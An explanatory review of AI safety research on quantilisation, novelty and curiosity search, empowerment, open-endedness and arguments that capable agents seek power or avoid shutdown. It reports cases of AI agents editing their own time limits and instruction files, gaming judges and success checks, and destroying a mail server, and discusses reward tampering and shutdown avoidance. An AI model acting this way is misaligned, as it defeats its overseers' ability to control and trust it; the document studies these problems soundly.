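Suppose a person might take any of 1,000 equally likely actions, and one of them does 1,000 points of damage that the objective ignores. Imitating the person does 1 point of damage on average. If the harmful action also scores highest on the objective, a maximiser always picks it and does 1,000 points of damage. A 0.1-quantiliser picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring actions, so it does 10 points of damage on average, which is exactly the bound. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this kind of random choice to picking from a large heap of apples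 with only one rotten apple in it.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because choosing from n answers makes no answer more than n times as likely. But Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n can still reduce true quality if n is too large, so limiting the harm that selection can add does not ensure that selection helps.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee is useful. Suppose the stated objective never underestimates an action, and people's demonstrations lose k points on average through things it leaves out. A quantiliser's true performance is then at least

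average stated score of the quantiliser − k/q

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the guarantee subtracts 10 points, compared with 1 for imitation. The quantiliser is therefore sure to beat imitation only if its average stated score is more than 9 points higher. If the objective can also underestimate actions without limit, Carey proves that only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, the aim was to keep a one-legged robot moving forward, but the stated reward was for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers outperformed them. However, the quantilisers clearly beat imitation only on the one-legged robot, and only with q = 0.01. On the other two tasks they did slightly worse than imitation. In practice, a small q also discards most of the data. With q = 0.01, about 38 of the robot's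 3,835 demonstrations remain, and about four of the 380 for a pinball game.

The most serious objection to quantilisation is that its guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If people's ordinary actions are already risky, multiplying the risk by 10 may be unacceptable. The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many choices. If it separately quantilises five decisions with q = 0.1, a particular harmful sequence can become 100,000 times as likely. Quantilising over complete plans avoids this, but requires a realistic distribution of complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for a version with repeated decisions, assuming the hidden costs are independent. Training a large model to quantilise is harder still. One writer in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem and prefers to give agents diminishing returns from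 success.

Another approach is to give the agent a target or a range, as a thermostat has. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes an attempt to design agents without a function to maximise, and *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) considers agents that meet several targets on average. A room that is at 40°F half the time and 100°F the other half still averages 70°F, so the designer may also need to limit how far each result can be from the target.

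A more basic objection is that a target constrains only the quantity it is set for. In the recommender example, meeting a revenue target of 5 without wasting resources would leave well-being at 7.5 and produce the best total. But the system would also meet the target if it reduced well-being to −80 in the process. To rule that out, the operator would have to set a separate range for well-being and for anything else the system could damage.

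## Searching without an objective

Some researchers leave the target out on purpose. They argue that rewarding a program for getting closer to a distant goal can stop it from reaching that goal, and that it may do better by looking for something else, such as behaviour it has not produced before.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call an objective deceptive if following it leads a search away from the steps needed to reach it. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls their fingers apart. To get free, the wearer first has to push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

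### Novelty search

Their alternative, novelty search, is an evolutionary algorithm. Such algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the highest-scoring ones with small random changes and discard low scorers. The score normally measures progress towards an objective. Novelty search replaces it with a measure of how unusual each candidate's behaviour is:

1. Run the candidate and describe what it did in numbers, such as the position where a robot finished.
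2. Measure the distance from this description to those of the current population and of an archive of earlier behaviours.
3. Average the distances to the k nearest ones. This average is the novelty score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the highest scorers and repeat.

Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots in the corridor finished on squares 1, 2 and 3. If a robot finishes on square 2, its two nearest neighbours are 0 and 1 squares away, so it scores their average, 0.5. A robot that finishes on square 5 scores 2.5. Once that result is in the archive, the next robot to finish on square 5 scores only 1.

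Lehman and Stanley used this method to evolve small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a score based on the robot's straight-line distance from the goal when time ran out, and again with parents chosen at random.

| | Novelty | Distance from goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze: runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
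| Easier maze: average robots tested before success | 18,274 | 56,334 | Not reported |
| Harder maze: runs that solved it | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Harder maze with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal. A robot stuck in one scored well on distance, while a robot that set off along the real route scored worse and left fewer descendants. Under novelty search, finishing in a dead end no longer scored well once several robots had done so. Random selection performed poorly, which shows that the novelty score was guiding the search, unlike the random rewards that moved language models in no consistent direction.

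When the researchers removed two walls, a robot could wander into the empty space outside and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then did not perform significantly better than search guided by the distance score.

Novelty search also worked on a two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. Over 50 runs, it produced robots that travelled 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for robots selected by distance travelled. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best one selected by distance walked 6.8 metres.

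The straight-line distance was a poor measure of progress, so these experiments don't show that objectives in general are harmful. Distance along the correct route would not have led the search into dead ends. But as Lehman and Stanley argue, a designer who could calculate that distance would already know the way through. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* generalises the argument, claiming that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score indicates which way to go.

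An ambitious objective can still be useful. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI surprised its developers, notes that AI systems have now solved important open problems in mathematics. People had set definite goals for those problems in advance. Lehman and Stanley also warn against concluding that novelty search is better. They suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution, then an objective to refine it.

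### Curiosity and prediction error

Reinforcement learning has a similar method, usually called curiosity. A second network predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the agent's reward is the size of the error:

reward = (predicted observation − actual observation)²

The network learns from every step, so its errors shrink in familiar places and the agent gets more reward by going to unfamiliar ones. In practice, the network predicts a numerical summary of the next image, because predicting every pixel works badly.

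In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the game score or a signal that a game had ended. The researchers removed the end-of-game signal because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, rewarding an agent just for staying alive is enough to produce a high score.

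The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network summarised the images. Beating a random agent is a low bar, but in some games they did about as well as agents trained on the score. In Breakout, each broken brick made the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the last life brought back the familiar full wall. The agent therefore had a reason to keep the ball in play, which also earned it points. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros.

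In two-player Pong, Burda and colleagues put curiosity-driven agents in control of both paddles. The rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the game emulator could handle, and its colours began to change at random. The agents had learned to return the ball, a useful skill in Pong, but neither was rewarded for winning a point.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in games because game designers guide players with a steady supply of new challenges. In Breakout and Mario, a player has to play well to see anything new. The maze walls had a similar role in novelty search, since they left few ways to finish somewhere new without learning to navigate. In other games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, either exploring had little to do with scoring or the agent explored badly, and curious agents could do worse than random ones. A designer who relies on novelty therefore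 needs the environment to make useful behaviour the main source of it.

### The noisy television

A source of endless random change breaks that connection. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability each time the agent presses a button. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which always leaves a squared error of 0.25, however much the network learns. With γ = 0.9, pressing the button forever earns a total discounted reward of 2.5, while the reward for exploring a predictable corridor eventually falls to zero.

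Burda and colleagues built a version of this thought experiment. Their maze had nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone never found that room, while one that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

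Anything the network can't learn to predict, because the network is too small or its input doesn't include the cause, has the same effect as truly random changes.

Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that a developer, Whidden, trained to play Pokémon Red by rewarding it for screens that differed enough from earlier ones. The agent soon left its starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new combinations. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The problem was easy to fix because its cause was visible on screen. Dharna and colleagues point out that using more abstract observations might only move the problem, since an agent could find endless novelty at that level too.

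### Empowerment

Another general-purpose reward is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions can carry about the state it will be in a fixed number of steps later. When nothing happens at random, the formula is

empowerment = log₂(number of different states the agent can reach)

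Suppose the robot in the three-by-three room can move to a neighbouring square or stand still. From the centre it can reach five squares in one step, for an empowerment of 2.3 bits. From a corner it can reach three, for 1.6 bits. With a flat battery it can reach only the square it is on, for 0 bits.

A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore stay near the centre and keep its battery charged, even though its reward doesn't include battery charge and it has no goal that requires keeping its options open. Theorists have proved related results for agents that do have goals. The robot will also tend to avoid finishing, because an absorbing state has only one possible future. Parking on the mat would reduce its empowerment to zero, so the designer would need a separate reward to make it park.

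The noisy television is much less attractive to such an agent. The agent can control whether the picture changes but not which picture appears, so the button adds at most 1 bit to its empowerment over one step, however many channels there are.

### Open-endedness and the observer

Research on open-endedness aims at systems that never run out of new things to produce. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the idea by what an observer can predict. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, programs or game strategies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

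- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The first condition means that an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict than what came before. The second means that an observer who has seen more of the sequence predicts the rest better.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned the probabilities has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it fails the second, because the earlier kinds don't help predict the next one. A system that designs aircraft could meet both conditions for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could never learn the principles.

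No one can watch an infinite sequence, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for open-endedness over a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Another example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Its successive strategies surprised experts, but experts could learn from them. AlphaGo was trained to win games, so a system can be open-ended by this definition and still have a definite objective.

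### Whether these systems lack an objective

Every one of these methods still prefers some results to others, and a designer decides what the preference depends on:

| Method | What it favours | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Behaviour far from earlier behaviour | Which features of behaviour count |
| Curiosity | Results the network predicts badly | What the network has to predict |
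| Empowerment | States with more futures the agent can control | Which states count as different, and how far ahead to look |
| Open-endedness | Artifacts that are new and learnable | The observer and the measure of error |

Lehman and Stanley's experiments show how much this choice matters. Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs when they described each robot by its finishing position, but in 11 of 40 when they described it only by its distance from the goal. The distance description treated robots in quite different places as the same. Finishing position was a helpful description because the task was to reach a position. They also had to test whether each robot had reached the goal, because novelty search has no other stopping criterion. Hughes and colleagues say explicitly that, under their definition, the observer's measure of error determines what is interesting.

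The phrase "no objective" is therefore inaccurate. At any given moment, the score in these methods gives a definite ranking of the candidates, even though there is no target or upper limit. Unlike the paperclip maximiser's ranking, novelty search's ranking keeps changing, because each success lowers the score for repeating it. For a designer who wants a solved maze, novelty is a mis-specified objective that happens to work well in some environments.

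Nachkov and colleagues write that "there is no absolute open-endedness", even for agents that invent their own tasks, because even a system prompt as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment" constrains the agent.

Several recent systems use a language model to judge what is new or worthwhile. Dharna and colleagues describe a problem with this in ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and tries to fill an archive with every combination of ten skills. One model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described its code as needing advanced skills, and the second model copied those descriptions. The archive filled up with simple scripts labelled with advanced skills. The developers solved this by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

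In another case, researchers turned a language model's judgments of progress in the dungeon game NetHack into a reward. Their agent was credited with finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, in 40% of attempts, a task that earlier methods had often failed. But the agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so that monsters changed their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success accepted this. The researchers suspected that a better explorer had reached a loophole that weaker ones had missed.

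### Safety objections and replies

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. They adopt the definition of open-endedness by novelty and learnability, and infer that a safety test can cover only the kinds of output that exist at the time of the test. A safe result is therefore little evidence about the safety of more unusual outputs later. They add that the system's values may drift as it changes, and that people may be unable to reproduce or trace the steps that led to a harmful result.

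The definition supports only part of this. An endless series of surprising melodies would be hard to predict but not dangerous, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment. Their argument about unpredictability also concerns an observer who has stopped learning. Under the second condition, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next.

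Hughes and colleagues argue that a system stops being open-ended for people once they no longer understand its output, so building one properly includes keeping people informed. In practice, though, a system can keep running after it stops meeting this definition. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to steer such a system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

Sheth and colleagues cite several incidents involving OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. In one, it reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and its user did not notice for two weeks. Some OpenClaw add-ons explicitly allow an agent to rewrite its prompts and memory without asking. The public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-ons within 60 days of launch, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it.

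These reports show that agents can already alter the instructions meant to guide them, but are weak evidence about open-ended search because OpenClaw works on its users' tasks and receives no reward for novelty. Insecure add-ons are also a familiar problem in ordinary software. Sheth and colleagues call such cases precursors.

The AI Scientist, which proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them, is a closer match. Its developers told Dharna and colleagues that it occasionally edited the scripts that ran its experiments. After one experiment exceeded the two-hour limit, it changed the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it made a script launch itself repeatedly until it crashed. The developers found these attempts easy to spot and block. They gave no rate, so we can't tell from these cases whether an agent that chooses its own research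 questions does this more often than one with an assigned question.

Defenders of open-ended methods reply that the same search can make other systems safer. Rainbow Teaming, for instance, builds a varied archive of prompts that provoke unsafe answers from a language model, so that developers can find the model's weaknesses. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first version also found prompts that fooled the model scoring the answers, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. A judge that compared answers with one another, instead of scoring each separately, was harder to fool.

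Others hope that groups of agents will learn to cooperate without being told to, or worry that strict limits would block valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues answer that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a less constrained setting. They also say they are asking for safety work before deployment rather than a general halt, and they would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery.

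Their proposals include running agents in isolated environments, limiting how much each artifact may differ from the last, and having people choose which artifacts the system builds on. A cap on novelty would slow the search and might exclude the odd intermediate steps that Lehman and Stanley consider essential. Isolation restricts what an agent can affect and leaves it free to explore inside its environment, but its operators must keep the limits where the agent can't edit them, unlike the two-hour limit in The AI Scientist.

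## Do undefined final goals make an agent dangerous?

The AI Scientist doubled its own time limit because more time was useful for finishing the experiment, even though nobody had given it the goal of running for longer. According to a well-known argument, time, resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent with an undefined final goal will probably seek them, even at people's expense. Whether this follows depends partly on what "undefined" means.

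The agent may have no final goal at all. Decision theorists usually represent a final goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that a system that gives every outcome the same number has in effect no final goals and hardly counts as an agent. It would have no reason to prefer running to being switched off, and if it followed decision theory strictly, it would choose between them at random. A real language model without a task is less random and falls back on habits from training, as Szeider's experiments suggested. It can still do damage, but by accident rather than in pursuit of a goal.

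Or the agent may have a definite final goal that nobody chose, like the policy that kept collecting keys when most of them were useless. It would pursue this goal competently in many situations, and nobody could tell it from an agent with the intended goal as long as the situations resembled training. The argument for danger is mainly about agents like this.

A goal that somebody chose can also become undefined if its terms no longer refer to anything in the agent's ontology, its model of what exists. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Such an agent would behave as intended until it learned something new. It might then stall or start pursuing a reinterpreted version of the goal, and tests run before the discovery would not show which.

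### Ontological crises

In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The region has not changed, but the agent can no longer calculate how good any state of it is.

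De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. For each state in the new model, the agent works out which states of the old model it might correspond to, and with what probabilities. The new state's value is the average value of those old states, weighted by those probabilities. A program searches for a translation that lets either model replace the other. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would have made directly. The two models should also predict the same observations.

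De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best translation from ten attempts was:

| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
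| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent should therefore go to the fifth square, as most people would expect. Other goals are harder to translate. If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, this table would give the new third square a value of about 0.5 and the new fourth square a value of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. But the designer might have meant "third from the left" rather than "next to the right-hand end". Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, just as the mat and the lamp marked the same corner of the training room. The method selects the second reading, but it can't recover an intention the original goal didn't express.

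De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

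### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out where such manipulation could lead. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. An agent that seeks reward would use the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1 on every step. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start doing this at the latest when its confidence that the box exists passes

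1/(2 − r)

For an expected reward of 0.5, that is 67%.

Ring and Orseau then suppose that the environment can also alter the agent's code. They define a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 on every step that its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In a simple case where the only alternative to the original code is a program that always does the same thing and earns nothing, the reward-seeking agent has the same best policy as the survival agent. The box supplies full reward on every step, so the agent can lose reward only by losing the code that operates the box. The agent would therefore behave the same way whether the designer had set up the reward for playing chess or for cleaning floors.

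The survival agent's goal is not under-specified, since it ranks every possible future by how long the agent's code stays intact, but it ignores everything else. How dangerous the agent is therefore depends on what threatens it and on the easiest way to remove the threat. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways an agent might reach safety. A survival agent can also be timid. If the environment briefly deletes its code whenever it takes a certain action, it may learn never to take that action again and so never discover that the action has become safe.

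These results are about idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They also assume that the agent seeks the reward signal itself, which agents trained by ordinary methods may not do.

### The argument for danger by default

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the argument that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting the utility function from modification, avoiding harm to the system and acquiring resources.

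Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file a tax return to stay out of trouble, not because they feel an urge to. He divides the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

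One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi indefinitely. It can calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal and if it has more computers. Because pi has no last digit, more computers are always useful. Keeping the goal may matter more to such an agent than its own survival, since a copy with the same goal could carry on the work. But Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes change its final goals deliberately. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises if others could verify the change and would then trust it.

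Combined with what earlier sections said about training, the argument has four premises:

1. Training leaves the agent's final goal open.
2. A capable agent nevertheless pursues some goal consistently.
3. Most goals make it useful to gain resources and keep running.
4. An agent that gains resources and keeps running comes into conflict with human control.

If all four are true, a sufficiently capable agent is likely to resist or displace the people in charge of it unless its developer acts to prevent this.

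### Open goals and random goals

There is good evidence that training can leave a goal open, but that does not make the goal random. The robot's training in the room with the mat and the lamp fitted three goals but ruled out countless others, such as parking in the middle. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that an agent trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. Gallow then sets this objection aside to see whether the argument works even for random goals.

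Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument needs a much worse mismatch than anyone has demonstrated. An agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal, but nobody would worry about it. To threaten humanity, an agent would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the harm. Thorstad also notes that many of the known examples of misgeneralised goals, such as collecting keys, come from very simple systems.

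Language models know a great deal about what people value. Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it proposed sensible research strategies. Thorstad then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It refused, saying that its purpose was to save lives and prevent suffering, though the goal it was given mentioned neither.

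This is reasonable evidence that a model can supply the missing parts of a goal when someone asks about them directly. It is weaker evidence about what a model does during a task. Qwen3.5-Plus noticed mid-task that it had no stated goal and bought the curtains anyway. The orthogonality thesis also implies that an agent could understand human values perfectly and still pursue something else. So the first premise is well supported if it means only that training can produce a goal nobody chose, but much less so if it means that the goal is likely to be extreme.

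### Consistent goals and incoherent failures

Omohundro supports the second premise by arguing that a system able to improve itself will tend to work out exactly what its goals are and express them as a utility function. Others argue that training or competition should remove inconsistent preferences, because an agent that would pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A could keep swapping until it had no money left. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility because this is standard in the field, but is sceptical of the argument that optimisation must make them do so.

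Rohin Shah has argued that a system can be capable without being directed at a goal. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that paces the corridor for ever maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of moves and 0 to everything else. But we can't infer from that function that the robot would protect its battery or resist being stopped. The second premise supports such predictions only for an agent that considers different ways to bring about an outcome and chooses among them, which is close to the demanding definition that Ngo and colleagues gave.

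*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the best-known theorem about power-seeking. Its lead author, Alex Turner, has since argued that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. Reward shapes the policy during training, but the policy need not represent the reward, let alone try to obtain more of it. If Turner is right, the agent that Ring and Orseau describe is a poor model of what ordinary training produces. But this objection doesn't refute the second premise, because an agent that doesn't pursue reward can still consistently pursue something else, such as keys.

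Evidence from long-running language models counts against the premise more directly. In *BioBlue*, models pushed a quantity far past its target, which lost them points, and some agents in the long biology analyses repeated commands that had already failed. This behaviour served no obvious goal, so these models were not competently pursuing a wrong one.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a more destructive case, in which an agent deleted its own mail server while trying to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password instead, and it apparently did not recognise that its owner would also lose the use of the server. The paper compares this to the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting a program to work out what an action will and will not change. An agent that valued resources and keeping its options open would have had good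 reason to keep the server.

A defender of the argument can reply that these failures come from limited ability and may become rarer as models improve. A person who makes foolish mistakes still has goals. Tarsney also expects developers to make systems more agentic on purpose, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. The evidence so far suggests that an agent can do serious damage without a consistent goal, but it doesn't show how consistent a more capable agent would be.

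### A theorem about shutdown

Turner and colleagues expressed the third premise mathematically. Suppose a robot stands at a junction. One exit leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a hallway, from which the robot can enter any one of three rooms and stay there for ever. We don't know its reward function, so we draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution.

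If γ is very close to 1, almost all that matters is where the robot ends up, so the best policy is to go to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have it, so shutdown is best in a quarter of reward draws and staying on is best in the rest. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only 1% of draws. The robot usually avoids shutdown, even without a reward for survival, because another end state usually has a higher reward.

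At lower values of γ, the hallway's own reward matters too. If every reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, then

probability that shutdown is best = 1/2 − γ/4

This is 27.5% at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0, the robot considers only its next step, and the figure is 50%.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average, over possible reward functions, of what the best policy could earn from there. They leave out the starting state's reward and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. In this example, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

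The theorem also holds without independent random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be distributed among the four end states in 24 ways, and the highest falls on shutdown in 6 of them. Turner and colleagues prove that if the end states on one branch include a copy of those on another, at least as many arrangements favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

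The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that its policy is optimal and that the branches have the required symmetry. It also treats the reward for shutdown like any other reward, but designers usually set it to zero, which can strengthen or weaken the result. If shutdown earns 0 and each room is equally likely to earn more or less than that, shutdown is best only when all three rooms earn less, which happens in one draw in eight. If every room has a negative reward, shutdown is always best, as with the termination bias described earlier.

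*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem beyond optimal policies. It covers many procedures whose parameters can redirect them from one outcome to another, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. The conclusion is still a count of possible parameter settings, not an estimate of which ones training is likely to produce.

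### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad tests this kind of counting with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In one of these states, the agent might count sheep. If Dreamland has nine such states in the example above, then by the same reasoning the highest reward is in Dreamland for 9 of every 12 draws, so most agents would choose to go there.

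If this works, developers have an easy way to make agents retire safely. If it doesn't, the likely reason is that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally and so treat them as one. But then the number of states in a branch doesn't reliably predict what agents will choose, and the original shutdown argument relied on that number. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer. A defender could say that real-world outcomes, unlike nine versions of counting sheep, differ in ways agents care about. This is plausible, but it requires an assumption about what agents are likely to care about, which the theorem was supposed to avoid.

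Thorstad also argues that the existence of many bad arrangements doesn't make them likely. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, without making the person any more dangerous.

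Turner and colleagues partly accept this point. They note that developers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some arrangements may be more likely than others. But they say a reward without bad incentives may still be hard to specify.

Training can make the robot more or less likely to choose shutdown. Suppose training has made one of the three rooms worth 0.9 to the robot and the other two less, but never included shutdown. The value of shutdown could then still be anything from 0 to 1, so shutdown is best in only 10% of draws, which is worse for human control than the original 25%. If training had also made shutdown worth 0.95, the robot would choose it every time. The theorem is therefore a reason to find out what an agent has learned about being switched off, but not a good estimate of how a trained agent will behave.

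### What random desires favour

Gallow also assumes we know little about the agent's goal, but lets the agent care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. In a single choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is then equally likely to prefer either. An agent that enjoys calculating pi, for instance, might not want to take time off to seize more computers. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their aims, but most don't try to become one because it would take time and they might fail.

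Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome might suit an agent very well or very badly, while the value of an act with many possible outcomes tends to average out near the middle. The certain act is therefore more often the best of several, and more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.

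Agents with random desires also tend to keep those desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between prizes a and b, and could first change its desires so that it would certainly pick a. It could keep its desires and get a, keep them and get b, or change them and get a. If it values each of these three results independently and at random, changing is best in only a third of cases. This supports Bostrom's claim that agents will usually protect their goals.

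The remaining bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. If an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, today's prize is the best in only one case out of ten, so the agent will usually wait. The theorem about shutdown uses the same reasoning, so Gallow and Turner agree on this point.

But an agent may risk its life to keep more choices open. In another example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play, other things being equal. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but doesn't show that catastrophe is the default outcome.

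Tarsney offers a partial defence of the thesis. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of gambles, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every gamble that another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will almost certainly choose it. Survival roughly fits this description because an agent that stays alive can usually still do nothing, and free information fits because an agent can ignore it.

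Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Consider ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent's chance of a good outcome is then:

| What the agent wants | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can favour one outcome |
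|---|---|---|
| To avoid a single bad outcome | 100% | 92% |
| To get a single good outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent satisfied by most outcomes does better by ruling one out, while an agent satisfied by few does better by favouring one. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about an agent's goal, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what it will probably choose. So the third premise holds in some situations, but in others we can't use it to predict anything without specifying what kind of goal the agent has.

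Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Bostrom refers to increasing the chances that the agent will realise its goal, but what this means is especially unclear for open-ended goals. An agent that calculates pi for ever never finishes, so someone would have to decide whether promoting its goal means calculating more digits, calculating them sooner or being less likely to stop.

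### Power and human control

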